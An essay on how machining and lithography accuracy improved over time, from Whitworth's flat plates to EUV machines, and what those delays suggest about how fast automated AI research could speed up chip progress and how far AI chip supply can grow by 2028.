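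The micrometer could be no more accurate than its screw, so the accuracy of screw-making limited the accuracy of measurement. A lathe that cuts a new screw by following an old one copies the old one's errors. A long nut reduces some of these errors because it rests on many threads at once. If errors vary at random from thread to thread, a nut that grips 100 threads makes them about ten times smaller, but it doesn't reduce an error that builds up steadily along the whole screw.

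From 1840, Whitworth developed a machine that combined the screw with the flat plate to measure a bar between two flat faces. He showed it at the Great Exhibition of 1851. In theory, it could detect a difference of a millionth of an inch, or about 25 nm, between the lengths of two bars, which is much easier than measuring the true length of either. Workshops could not make parts to anything like this precision, so fabrication was still the bottleneck.

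In the 1880s the American physicist Henry Rowland built engines that ruled more than 14,000 parallel grooves per inch on metal mirrors, so that the mirrors spread light into its colours. The light was a severe test of the spacing, because regular errors produced false lines in the spectrum. Measurement was therefore good enough, and the difficulty was making the screw that moved the mirror between grooves. Rowland ground the screw inside a long nut for about two weeks, repeatedly reversing the nut so that the two parts wore away each other's errors.

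Carl Edvard Johansson, who worked at a Swedish arms factory, worried that the parts of its rifles were not interchangeable, according to *Some in-process measurement challenges for ultra precision production* (Shore, 2016). Around 1900 he patented sets of steel blocks with very flat, parallel faces, which a worker could stack to make up a required length. Taking one block from each of three groups of ten gives a thousand lengths. Factories far apart could now check their gauges against the same sizes. Henry Ford later employed Johansson because assembly lines depend on checking beforehand that the parts will fit.

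*Length and Dimensional Measurements at NIST* (Swyt, 2001) describes how the US National Bureau of Standards (NBS, now NIST) checked the blocks. Before 1917 it used a chain of comparisons that led back to a metal bar, the national copy of the metre. Each comparison added error, and Swyt estimates the total uncertainty at 0.75 µm. In 1922 NBS switched to interferometry, which splits a beam of light, recombines the two halves and measures distances from the resulting bright and dark bands. Using the wavelength of light instead of the chain of comparisons reduced the uncertainty to about 0.075 µm. It fell to 0.025 µm in 1935, when NBS could first measure the length of a block as finely as Whitworth's machine could in theory compare two bars in 1851.

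Measurement was the limit in this case. By 1917 manufacturers were making their best parts to within 6.25 µm and wanted 2.5 µm. An inspector's gauge should be more accurate than the part it checks, and the laboratory that calibrates the gauge should be more accurate still. In *Challenges to NIST in Dimensional Metrology* (1992), Swyt gives the customary factor as ten at each step and the usual minimum as four, so the laboratory has to be 16 to 100 times as accurate as the part.

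Progress was much slower after 1935. By 2001 the uncertainty for short blocks was 0.008 µm, a threefold improvement in 66 years, although NBS's changing definitions of uncertainty make the comparison rough. This fits the idea that each technique brings rapid improvement at first and then little more, so a field advances by changing techniques.

Builders had always tried to make the slides of a machine perfectly straight, which was expensive. The next change was to correct the slides' errors by computer. NIST's *Three Dimensional Metrology* recounts how an NBS team did this in the 1970s. A moving slide can travel the wrong distance, stray in two directions and rotate in three. If these six errors repeat, a computer can store them in a table and subtract them.

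The team chose one of the best measuring machines, made by the Moore Special Tool Company, because a cheap one would have had large random errors that a table of corrections cannot remove. The Moore machine's two horizontal motions were repeatable to about 25 nm. The team mapped its errors at points 5 cm apart throughout its working space. They also added laser interferometers to measure distance, so the screw, one of the most accurate in the world, only had to move the parts.

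The difficulty of making straight slides had limited the accuracy of machine tools until builders began measuring the errors and correcting for them by calculation. A machine then had to be repeatable, but no longer had to be straight as well. This made accuracy cheaper, and industry adopted error maps within a few years. Machines still had to be built well, and for guidance on that NIST recommends *Foundations of Mechanical Accuracy*, a 1970 book by Wayne Moore of the company that made the machine. Weinhoffer recommends the same book for its detailed account of surface plates.

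### The pace on Taniguchi's chart

In 1983 the Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi published a chart of the accuracy that machining had reached during the century, with a forecast. It has separate lines for normal machining, precision machining (such as cutting with diamond tools), and ultraprecision machining (which includes removing material with ion beams). The figures below for 1980 and 2000 come from Swyt's 1992 report, which uses a trend from the early 1980s that is evidently Taniguchi's. The 2020 figures come from Zhang and colleagues.

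| Type of machining | 1980 | 2000 (forecast) | 2020 (forecast) | Gain per decade, 1980–2000 | Gain per decade, 2000–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7.5 µm | 1 µm | 0.2 µm | 2.7-fold | 2.2-fold |
| Precision | 75 nm | 10 nm | 5 nm | 2.7-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Ultraprecision | 5 nm | under 1 nm | under 0.3 nm | over 2.2-fold | about 1.8-fold |

The apparent slowdown after 2000 may partly reflect how different people read values off the chart.

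Swyt's 2001 paper cites a tenfold improvement in accuracy every twenty years for the middle of the twentieth century, or about 3.2-fold a decade. The paper's round figures imply slower improvement. Normal machining improved from about 10 µm between 1920 and 1940 to under 1 µm after 1980, which could be as little as 1.5-fold a decade. The most precise processes improved from about 1 µm to between 1 and 10 nm, or roughly 1.9- to 2.7-fold a decade. A fair range for the whole record is 1.5- to 3-fold a decade, or a doubling of accuracy every six to seventeen years. Sales of AI computing power have recently grown far faster.

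So the gains compounded, but not at an increasing rate. Under the test that Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI, that suggests weak feedback, especially as the number of engineers was probably growing. Strong feedback with a long delay could produce the same pattern. In Burtsev's formula, a loop with an *R* of 3 and a ten-year delay at most triples its gains every decade. The chart is consistent with both explanations.

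Zhang and colleagues judge that Taniguchi's forecasts were very close to what manufacturers could do by 2019, especially in ultraprecision work. A 2021 review, *Estimation of Minimum Uncut Chip Thickness during Precision and Micro-Machining Processes*, puts the limits at about 0.8 µm for conventional machining, 8 nm for precision machining and 0.8 nm for ultraprecision machining, which are 1.6 to 4 times coarser than the forecasts for 2020. But these limits are boundaries between categories, and the best machines may do better.

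The finest work can't keep getting more precise this way for long, because another threefold improvement on 0.3 nm would reach the width of a single atom, which is 0.1 to 0.2 nm. Polishers can make the average height of a surface more accurate than that, even though they can only remove whole atoms.

### Why the loop took decades

Weak demand caused some of the delay. When Whitworth and a fellow commissioner toured American industry in the 1850s, they found factories building both locomotives and spinning machines, partly because orders for one product were not always enough to keep a large works busy (Rosenberg 1963, *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910*, notes).

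*Technological change in ICT in light of ideas first learned* (Bresnahan, 2019) draws two ideas from that study. The first is technological convergence, meaning that industries with very different products face the same metalworking problems. The second is that toolmakers learn from all their customers and build up a shared pool of knowledge. Gunmaking techniques helped to make sewing machines, and in 1878 the first Columbia bicycles were built in a corner of a sewing machine factory. Lathes designed for bicycle hubs were later used to make locomotive crankpins. After 1900 carmakers became the largest customer, buying 25 to 30% of the machine tool industry's output. Toolmakers could therefore spread the cost of an improvement over many industries, but they often had to wait for the next mass market to appear.

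Demand also partly explains when measurement improved. Albert Michelson measured the metre in wavelengths of light in the 1890s, but NBS did not measure gauge blocks that way until manufacturers needed it to. Manufacturers sometimes needed more accuracy than laboratories could provide. Swyt's 1992 report found that NBS had needed an accuracy of about 0.5 µm to support the best normal machining of the 1980s, but had remained at 1 µm, using a machine it acquired in 1972.

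Materials and temperature caused delays that were harder to eliminate. Iron castings hold internal stresses that slowly bend them, so builders used to leave them to age for months before final machining. Heat treatment later cut the wait to about a day. Steel gauge blocks also changed length over time until the National Bureau of Standards developed more stable ones around 1960.

Steel expands by about 12 parts per million for each degree Celsius, according to Control Engineering's *Ultra-precision nanotechnology*, so a one-metre bar grows by about 12 µm per degree. The most precise machines are kept in surroundings that vary by less than a tenth of a degree, but even that could change the bar's length by up to 1.2 µm. Limiting the change to 25 nm would require holding the temperature to within about two thousandths of a degree. Engineers can correct for a known temperature or use a glass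 that barely expands, but a large piece of metal still takes hours to reach a steady temperature.

Slow work is easier to speed up than it looks, if someone will pay for it. Shore gives the example of telescope mirrors. In the 1990s the makers of the Keck telescopes in Hawaii produced one mirror segment a month. The European Extremely Large Telescope needs about 800 segments, which would have taken 66 years to make at that rate, so its builders wanted one a day. Engineers at Cranfield University in England designed a grinding machine that shapes a segment in 20 hours, measures it in about 4 and takes an hour to load.

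That is about thirty times faster than Keck's one a month, although the Keck rate covers the whole process and the new machine only grinds. It removes 90% of the unwanted material in the first hour. Most of the remaining time goes on getting the shape right to within a micrometre, and polishing must then bring the error below 20 nm. More power speeds up the rough work but also produces more heat, which distorts the part.

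How much of the delay came from slow thinking is the hardest part to judge. Many of the important ideas were available long before they spread. James Nasmyth, who had worked for Maudslay, wrote in a memoir on the website Bibliomania that he believed the method of making flat plates was "a very old mechanical 'dodge'". According to one of Whitworth's obituaries, reprinted by Grace's Guide, others had already suggested both the true plane and the measuring machine. An American lathe for shaping gunstocks, invented around 1820, was apparently still unknown in England when British officials saw it in 1853. An AI that read everything could have eliminated this delay in spreading ideas, but it could not have scraped the plates any faster, and it might not have found more buyers for them.

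But history records only the ideas people had, and nobody can now check whether a far better engineer could have found a quicker way to make a flat plate from the iron of 1830. The closest test is the arrival of cheap computing. According to another NIST report, traditional machining had improved mostly in gradual steps, and the trend towards greater precision accelerated once computers controlled the machines. Yet on the published figures, the machines of 2020 roughly matched or fell short of a forecast made in 1983, which they should have beaten if abundant calculation had transformed the pace of progress. Perhaps physical work held them back, or perhaps the easy gains were running out and progress would have slowed much more without computers.

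## What the history of lithography shows about the pace of chip progress

The history of machine tools leaves it unclear why progress took so long. The causes of delay in lithography are better documented, because the engineers who developed EUV have described what slowed them down. They printed the first pattern in 1985, and the first product with EUV-printed chips went on sale in 2019. Economists have also estimated how much research the whole chip industry needed for each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

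### What limits the width of a line

Light spreads as it passes through an opening, so a lithography machine blurs any pattern that is too fine. In a pattern of equal lines and gaps, the narrowest line it can print has a width of

*k*₁ × *λ* / NA

Here *λ* is the wavelength of the light, and NA is the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the optics focus on the wafer. NA equals the sine of half the cone's angle times the refractive index of whatever lies between the optics and the wafer. The factor *k*₁ covers everything else, including the shapes on the mask, the angles at which light strikes it, and the photoresist.

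In a single exposure, *k*₁ cannot go below 0.25. The finest stripes come from two beams that meet at the widest angle the optics allow. They repeat every *λ*/(2NA), and a line takes up half of each repeat, or *λ*/(4NA). Demanding production processes reach a *k*₁ of about 0.3.

| Machine | Wavelength | NA | Line width at *k*₁ = 0.3 | Limit at *k*₁ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 43 nm | 36 nm |
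| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 12 nm | 10 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 7.4 nm | 6.1 nm |

ASML first shipped the immersion machine in this form in 2007. It projects light through a layer of water, which allows its numerical aperture to exceed 1. EUV light has a wavelength 14 times shorter, but EUV machines print lines only 3.5 times narrower because their numerical aperture is much smaller.

Engineers can lower *k*₁ largely by calculation, for example by distorting the shapes on the mask so that they print correctly. But lowering it from 0.3 to the limit of 0.25 would make lines only a sixth narrower. A shorter wavelength or a larger aperture requires a new machine. The main way around the limit is to split one layer's pattern between several exposures. Chipmakers did this to keep shrinking circuits with immersion machines while they waited for EUV, but it added steps and created more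 chances for misalignment.

### How an EUV machine works

EUV machines make their light from tin. A generator fires 50,000 tin droplets a second through a vacuum, each about 30 µm wide. A powerful carbon dioxide laser hits each droplet twice, first to flatten it and then to turn it into a plasma about 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun. The plasma gives off EUV light, which a curved mirror collects. At 250 W, the level that made the machines productive enough for factories, each droplet supplies only about 5 millijoules of EUV light.

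Almost everything absorbs this light, including air and glass, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Even the mask is a mirror. An ordinary metal surface would reflect very little of the light, so the mirrors are coated with alternating films of molybdenum and silicon. An early version of the coating had 40 pairs of films, according to a talk at the EUV Lithography Symposium (2016). Each boundary between films reflects a little light, and each pair is about 7 nm thick, half a wavelength, so the reflections reinforce one another.

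According to *History of extreme ultraviolet lithography* (Kinoshita, 2005), a mirror reflects at most about 70% of extreme ultraviolet light. After ten reflections less than 3% is left, and each additional pair of mirrors halves it again. The source therefore has to be very powerful, and the optics have to produce a sharp image with very few mirrors.

### From the first image to working mirrors

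Around 1983 Hiroo Kinoshita was working at the Japanese telephone company NTT on a form of X-ray lithography that needed full-sized masks very close to the wafer. The masks were so troublesome that he considered using mirrors to shrink the pattern from a larger mask. Other researchers had proposed X-ray mirrors for microscopes and telescopes, but the coatings were not good enough. Then colleagues who studied superconducting films announced that they had made a multilayer of tungsten and carbon. Kinoshita's team used the idea to print its first pattern in 1985.

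The audience at a Japanese physics meeting in 1986 did not believe it. *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), an ASML history based on participants' memories, recounts that Andrew Hawryluk, who was developing a similar idea at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had an equally hostile reception and vowed never to speak about the subject again. A week later William Brinkman of Bell Labs telephoned him, and then persuaded the US Department of Energy to fund the research. By Kinoshita's account, the funding began in 1993.

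Researchers had shown well before then that the basic idea worked. The review *EUV Lithography* gives the resolution of Kinoshita's first demonstration as 4 µm, and by 1990 a group at AT&T had reached 50 nm. At the time, factories were printing lines several hundred nanometres wide. But AT&T's optics covered a small area and took their light from a particle accelerator. Engineers spent most of the next 29 years learning to print such lines across whole chips, quickly and reliably, with a light source that would fit in a factory.

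Mirrors were the first big obstacle. To keep the image sharp over a larger area, they had to be aspherical, meaning that their curve departs slightly from a sphere. A practical machine needed mirrors accurate to 0.5 nm or better, but around 1990 the best aspherical surfaces were accurate to about 8 nm. Tinsley, a Californian optics company, told Kinoshita that it could make the mirrors if someone could measure them. It polished each mirror, measured it and polished it again, so it could correct only the errors that the measurements detected.

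An interferometer normally compares a mirror with reference optics, and errors in those optics limit the measurement. Gary Sommargren at Livermore replaced the reference optics with light from the tip of a glass fibre, which spreads out in an almost perfect sphere. Like Whitworth's three plates, his method did not need a reference more accurate than the part. Tinsley reached 0.5 nm, and then 0.3 nm in 2000, using a different instrument with a computer-generated hologram.

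That is roughly a 27-fold improvement in a decade, compared with 1.5- to 3-fold for machining as a whole. Aspherical mirrors had lagged behind simpler shapes, so some of the gain was catching up. Tinsley had also improved its methods while making corrective optics for the Hubble Space Telescope. Still, this is good evidence that a physical technology can improve much faster than its long-run trend when a customer needs one specific thing and someone finds a way to measure it.

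### The long struggle for a brighter source

Government funding alone would not have been enough to turn EUV into a product. Nat Ceglio, Hawryluk's manager at Livermore, helped persuade Intel and other companies to back it. According to Chip History's *Nat Ceglio*, EUV was appealing because it used a mask and a self-contained machine, so it fitted the way factories already worked. However, Sandia Lab News reports that the industry voted EUV down as a dead end, then two years later voted it the most probable solution.

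American chipmakers formed a consortium, EUV LLC, which ran from about 1997 to 2002 and paid three national laboratories to develop extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Sandia designed and assembled the prototype, the Engineering Test Stand. In 2002 it printed patterns with a high-power laser-plasma source for the first time, as *EUV lithography passes first test* (2002) reported.

ASML began its own EUV programme in 1997 and started working with the Americans in 1999. In 2001 it gave a small group modest resources to build a prototype, and in 2006 it shipped the first two to research centres in Belgium and New York State. More money would probably have shortened those five years, but ASML was also developing immersion machines, and its customers did not need EUV yet.

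By then the light source was the main obstacle. In 2005 the industry's roadmap had EUV in use for chip production by 2009. Kinoshita estimated that a machine would need 115 W to print 100 wafers an hour, but the best sources gave about 10 W, enough for roughly nine. A more sensitive photoresist could have cut the power needed to about 30 W, but sensitive resists tended to produce rougher lines.

Electrical discharges and lasers were rival ways to make the plasma. According to Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography revisited*, discharges looked better in the early 2000s, before lasers proved easier to scale up. The San Diego company Cymer had an unstable 30 W laser source in 2007 and first showed how to reach 250 W in 2014. That date probably refers to an early demonstration, since making 250 W dependable took several more years. Hofman reports that customers began to invest heavily only in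 2018, once ASML could supply a 250 W source that let a machine print 125 wafers an hour.

It is hard to say how much of this delay better thinking could have avoided. Jos Benschop, who led ASML's programme from the start, says the team always had ideas for dealing with the next problem. That suggests ideas were not scarce, although he is describing his own company's success. Good ideas could still have been slow to find. Danny Brown, who worked on the source, remembers early results so promising that the team thought the job might be easier than expected. The hardest part was reaching 250 W in a full-scale vessel, which they had to build before they could see everything that would go wrong. A much better physicist might have predicted some of those failures, or chosen lasers over discharges sooner.

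EUV also depended on ASML's suppliers. The laser company Trumpf says its part took more than 40 years of research and over 20 years of work with ASML (Kuo, 2026, *Trumpf builds EUV moat with 40 years of chip tech*). In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to help pay for ASML's research, and ASML bought Cymer the following year.

Samsung received the first pre-production machine in 2010 but did not sell a phone with EUV-printed chips until nine years later. The weak light source explains much of that delay. Benschop adds that chipmakers also needed one or two nodes to learn how to use the machines, while they adapted masks, resists and design software to EUV and to one another. Benschop had once predicted volume production for 2006, and told a workshop in 2019 that EUV was 13 years late.

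Immersion lithography took far less time than EUV. ASML introduced its first immersion machine in 2003 and a volume production model in 2006. Adding water to an existing machine left the light source and most of the factory's process unchanged, whereas EUV required a new source, new optics, new masks, new resists and a vacuum. A single figure for the delay in lithography research would therefore be misleading. An AI could pursue the changes that leave most of the existing process intact, though such changes tend to run out.

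A Chinese company's attempt to repeat part of this work gives some idea of how much it helps to know that EUV is possible. In October 2026 Langdao Silex unveiled a 15 W source, about as powerful as the leaders' sources twenty years earlier. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimates that it is three to five years from mass production. If that is right, a latecomer could make in a few years the progress that took the pioneers more than a decade, which would mean that much of the original delay was spent finding out what works. But the estimate may be optimistic. The industry's 2005 roadmap put EUV production only four years away, and it took 14. Langdao Silex also has yet to solve the problems that delayed Cymer, which were power and long-term stability.

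### High-aperture EUV

The latest machines increase the aperture from 0.33 to 0.55 and keep the same kind of light source. This required much larger mirrors, and the optics company Zeiss had to find new ways to make and measure them. In 2022 ASML expected customers to use the machines in volume production in 2025.

Intel had just finished installing the first high-NA EUV lithography machine at its Oregon site in April 2024, according to *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon* (Cutress, 2026). The machine weighed 165 tons, and Intel expected to need several months of calibration before it could run test wafers. The first high-volume processors followed more than two years later, in July 2026, according to *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (ASML, 2026). By September, Intel had put over a million wafers through its high-NA machines, including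 those used for testing and research.

So high-aperture EUV was about a year late, much less than the earlier delay of 13 years. Intel still uses it cautiously, for only certain layers of some laptop processors, and can print the same layers on the older EUV machines. This gives Intel extra output and experience, but not yet the smaller features that the new optics allow.

The mask is part of the difficulty. The new optics shrink its pattern eightfold in one direction instead of fourfold, so a standard 6-inch mask covers only half the usual area of the wafer. Large AI chips need nearly all of that usual area. ASML (2026) explains that designers can fit their chips into the smaller space or have Intel stitch two exposures together. Intel has also campaigned for more than three years for masks twice as long, which mask makers, toolmakers and software companies would have to support.

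The other obstacle is price. Lapedus reports in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* that a high-aperture machine costs about $400 million, and that TSMC has no near-term plans to use one because of the price. TechInsights puts the price at about twice that of an ordinary EUV machine. TSMC can therefore afford to print some layers with two exposures on ordinary machines. Customers may delay buying a better technology even when it is ready, as happened with machine tools.

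Brighter light sources may be a cheaper way to get more from each machine. Shilov (2026), in *ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle accelerator chipmaking tech*, reports that ASML is committed to 1,000 W tin-plasma sources, four times as powerful as those that made EUV practical, and has passed over a particle accelerator.

### Eighteen times the research effort

Economists use Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, to study how chip progress as a whole responds to more research, which one machine's history cannot show. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

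In a 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by adding up the semiconductor research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, then dividing it by the average pay of highly educated workers. The result is the number of researchers the spending could have paid for. It rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while transistor counts kept growing by about 35% a year. Each unit of effort therefore produced one-eighteenth as much percentage growth in 2014 as in 1971.

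Soft Machines' *Eroom's law strikes again* is pessimistic about this record. "Eroom" is Moore spelled backwards, a reference to the exponential growth in the research cost of each doubling. The essay attributes most of that growth to diminishing returns from improving an already very complex technology. If the trend continues, each doubling will need a larger budget than the last, and companies may eventually stop paying.

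Transistor count doubled every two years for 43 years, or about 21 times. Effort rose 18-fold, which is about 4.2 doublings, because 2 to the power of 4.2 is roughly 18. Transistor count therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, see this as a favorable sign for acceleration in the chip technology loop. Their estimate, also about five, measures computing power per dollar instead of transistors. In their loop, better chips run more AI researchers, so progress in chips increases research effort. If each doubling of effort more than doubles chip performance, the next doubling of effort comes sooner, and progress accelerates.

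The two readings are compatible, as Charles Jones's growth model shows. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses it in this form:

growth rate of *A* = *θ* × *A*⁻ᵝ × *E*ˡ

*A* is the level of technology, *E* is research effort and *θ* sets the scale. The exponent *β* describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, and *l* describes how much extra effort helps at any given moment. If growth is steady, *l*/*β* is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of effort, which is about five here. If *l* = 1, *β* is about 0.2.

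A *β* above zero justifies the pessimism, since constant effort then brings slower and slower growth. But ideas became only 18 times harder to find over 21 doublings, which multiply the transistor count about two million times. If the number of researchers had grown in proportion to the transistor count, it would have far outpaced the rise in difficulty. The number of human researchers could not grow that fast, but the number of AI researchers might, because they run on chips.

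### How solid is the figure of five?

The answer depends on whose spending counts. Bloom and colleagues tried several definitions, and the last column below applies the same division to each.

| Research included | Rise in effort | Doublings of transistors per doubling of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted by each firm's share of chip patents | 8-fold | 7 |
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 5 |
| Broadest measure | 26-fold | 4.5 |
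| Intel only | 347-fold | 2.5 |

The Intel figure is weak evidence about the industry, because Intel was tiny in 1971, with 0.4% of the research spending. All these ratios are well above one.

Davidson and colleagues define the return in terms of cumulative effort, meaning all the research done so far. This definition gives the same answer if effort always grew at the same rate. But the industry was young in 1971. If its research before then amounted to only five years' work at the 1971 level, cumulative effort grew about 50-fold from 1971 to 2014, and the return falls to 3.7.

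EUV also drew on work outside the chip industry, including superconducting films, fusion research and a repair to a space telescope, and little of that work would appear in chip companies' budgets. Counting it would raise the effort behind each doubling in any one year, but it would lower the return only if the outside effort grew faster than the industry's own. The record also stops in 2014. It probably includes chip companies' early spending on EUV, but no commercial chip benefited from EUV until 2019.

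Davidson and colleagues first cut the return from five to three because they assume that thinking accounts for 60% of the inputs to chip research. They then double it to six because better chips also allow companies to train more capable AI. Finally, they reduce it to about four because researchers have already found the easiest ideas, and somewhat further because experts see limits approaching. Ignoring human obstacles such as regulation, they put the chance that the chip technology loop could sustain acceleration by itself at very roughly 65%.

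Limits on how far chips can improve could end the acceleration early. Forethought estimates that chips can improve about a hundredfold within the current paradigm. That is fewer than seven doublings, or about 13 years of progress at the pace of Moore's law, and a strong feedback loop would reach the limit sooner. A new kind of computing hardware could offer far more improvement, but would probably take a long time to develop, as EUV did.

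### The return to thought alone

The most serious problem is that research spending pays for laboratory equipment, trial wafers and time on costly machines as well as thinking. Bloom and colleagues convert all of this spending into an equivalent number of researchers, which is reasonable for measuring what progress costs. But an AI that multiplied the amount of thinking would not also increase the supply of wafers. Companies bought more thinking and more physical resources over those four decades, so the totals cannot show what either would have achieved without the other.

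Reducing the return from five to three does not solve this, because multiplying by 0.6 assumes that 1% more thinking adds 0.6% to research effort however scarce experiments become. With that assumption, which implies an elasticity of substitution of one between thinking and experiments, a thousandfold increase in thinking would raise research effort 63-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the same starting shares, no amount of thinking could raise it more than 2.5-fold unless experiments increased too.

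The lower elasticity would also stop the acceleration. With *β* = 0.2, progress speeds up by itself as long as 1% more thinking adds more than 0.2% to research effort. At an elasticity of 0.5, it adds less than that once thinking has grown sixfold with no increase in experiments. Both elasticities are only illustrations, but they show that a historical return of five doesn't settle whether the loop would keep accelerating or soon stop.

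The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that the gains from AI in any field of research depend on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. None of these can be measured separately from the record of Moore's law, but the history of EUV lithography gives a little evidence about the bottlenecks. Better judgement might have saved several years lost to disbelief in the 1980s and avoided some mistakes in developing the light source, but engineers would still have had to polish and measure mirrors, build full-scale sources and run wafers through factories.

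Research effort doubled only about once a decade between 1971 and 2014, which gave companies time to build laboratories, train suppliers and buy machines. Bloom and colleagues note that doubling research within a single year could bring more duplication and smaller gains than doubling it over a longer period. AI could increase the amount of thinking much faster than research effort grew in those decades, but experiments would still depend on existing factories and machines.

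## How fast the supply of AI chips can grow

In 2026 the chip industry ran short of the machines it needs to make more AI chips. In April Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, told shareholders that the company would avoid becoming the industry's bottleneck "by all possible means". By October he expected ASML's supply to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028, according to the Reuters analysis *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand*, published by KSL.

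In July, ASML (2026) said it could make about 65 ordinary EUV machines in 2026. It planned to raise that capacity by 30% for 2027, to about 85, and was studying another 30% increase for 2028, to about 110. ASML has managed faster growth before, as the 2026 figure is over 45% more than in 2025, according to Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). It is now looking for ways to make perhaps a dozen more machines a year on top of the 110.

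Most of this increase has to come from ASML's existing buildings. The company is shortening assembly times, and Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) reports that it plans to expand without new clean rooms, the dust-free halls where it assembles machines. ASML began building a second campus in Eindhoven on 8 September, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026), but KSL reports that the first phase of the Eindhoven expansion will not open until 2029.

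### From machines to gigawatts

In the March 2026 interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, calculated how much AI hardware these machines can support. His calculation is in gigawatts because companies measure AI data centres by the electricity they use.

A gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips needs about 55,000 wafers made on a 3 nm process, 6,000 on a 5 nm process and 170,000 wafers of memory. A 3 nm wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, so the 3 nm wafers alone need 1.1 million passes. Patel puts the total for all the wafers at about 2 million. A machine that prints 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time can make

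75 × 0.9 × 8,760 ≈ 590,000

passes a year, where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. Two million passes therefore take 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds to 3.5. Patel expects the world to have about 700 machines by the end of 2030, enough for 200 gigawatts of new AI chips a year.

ASML's later plans raise this slightly. If it delivers 110 to 122 machines in 2028 and stays at that level, the world will have roughly 730 to 820 by the end of 2030, enough for 210 to 235 gigawatts a year.

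Patel's estimate of 200 gigawatts is too high in one respect, because it assigns every machine to AI, although phones, PCs and ordinary servers need them too. But it also assumes the machines get no faster. At 125 wafers an hour, which ASML's machines could reach by about 2018, a gigawatt would take only about two machines, and 700 machines would support about 345 gigawatts. Patel's lower speed presumably reflects slower exposures in real production. Gigawatts measure electricity use, so if the next chips do twice as many calculations per watt, 200 gigawatts of them will do twice the work.

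For comparison, American data centres are adding about 20 gigawatts in 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI wants to be adding a gigawatt a week by 2030, about a quarter of Patel's limit, and Elon Musk wants to add 100 gigawatts a year in space. The limit is above either plan, but it might not be enough if both went ahead and Google and Anthropic each wanted as much as OpenAI.

Buyers could easily pay ASML to expand, but that would not get them many more machines next year. By Patel's figures, the 3.5 machines needed for a gigawatt of AI computing cost about $1.2 billion, while the gigawatt costs about $50 billion. Even if the machines wore out after a single year, doubling their price would raise the cost of a gigawatt by little more than 2%.

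### Why more machines add little at first

Factories keep EUV machines for many years, so one year's production is small compared with the number already in use. Patel estimates that 250 to 300 are in use. Adding 70 machines to 300 raises capacity by 23%. The table applies ASML's plan to a starting stock of 300, assuming factories retire none.

| Year | New machines | Machines in use at year's end | Growth in the year |
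|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 65 | 365 | 22% |
| 2027 | 85 | 450 | 23% |
| 2028 | 110 | 560 | 24% |

In this scenario, deliveries of EUV lithography machines grow by 30% a year, but the number in use grows by less than 25%. Tripling a stock of 300 machines in one year would take 600 new ones, about nine times what ASML can make in 2026.

Upgrades are quicker because they can be applied to machines already in use. Making 300 machines 10% faster adds as much capacity as 30 new ones, which is nearly half of ASML's output for 2026. Service and upgrades brought in €3.3 billion of ASML's €11.7 billion in sales in the third quarter, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026).

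Even if production of AI chips stopped growing, the number in use would still rise, because factories would keep adding to it. Owners also have a reason to keep old chips running. Patel argues that an H100, an Nvidia chip from the previous generation, is worth more than it was three years ago, because it can do more useful work running today's models and newer chips are scarce.

### How AI computing power grew faster than the machines

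AI computing power has grown threefold a year for the last decade, according to podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's film *What will computer chips look like in 2045?* (2026). The number of EUV machines grew much more slowly. Much of the difference came from better chips and from AI's growing share of the world's wafers, both funded by ever larger budgets.

According to Dylan Patel, Nvidia triples or quadruples the performance of its chips every two years. Some of this gain comes from using more silicon. The B200 joins two large dies in one package, and a version of Rubin will have four. Some also comes from calculating with shorter numbers. Nvidia designed the A100, released in 2020, mainly for 16-bit numbers, the next generation for 8-bit numbers, and Rubin mainly for 4-bit and 6-bit numbers. Going from 4 bits to one would take only two more halvings, so this source of growth will soon run out.

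AI's share of wafers is also limited. Nvidia is now the biggest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix, the largest memory maker. According to SemiAnalysis's figures, Nvidia will have about 70% of TSMC's 3 nm capacity by 2027, and that share can then grow at most 1.4-fold, to 100%. Patel concludes that phone and PC makers have almost no capacity left to give up.

Patel's own arithmetic suggests supply could grow more than that. Existing EUV machines could make 70 to 85 gigawatts of AI chips a year, several times what American data centres are adding. The comparison is rough, because other countries also build data centres and many of the chips going into them are older designs. Still, much of the world's EUV capacity probably serves other products. Moving it to AI would mean making fewer phones and computers and refitting many production lines.

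Once AI's share stops growing, total production of computing power might grow 1.5- to 1.7-fold a year instead of threefold. This rough estimate assumes that a chip's performance rises three- to fourfold in two years while the silicon in it doubles, so each wafer provides 22 to 41% more computing power every year. It also assumes 23% more machines a year. Faster machines or better yields would raise the estimate.

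Even if the industry can't get more wafers, better chip design could still get much more work out of each one, at least for some tasks. Patel says that Nvidia's Blackwell chips do about 20 times as much work as the previous generation on some large models when both answer each user at the same speed, although factories make both on the same node. Faster connections between chips account for much of the gain.

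### Which machines are short

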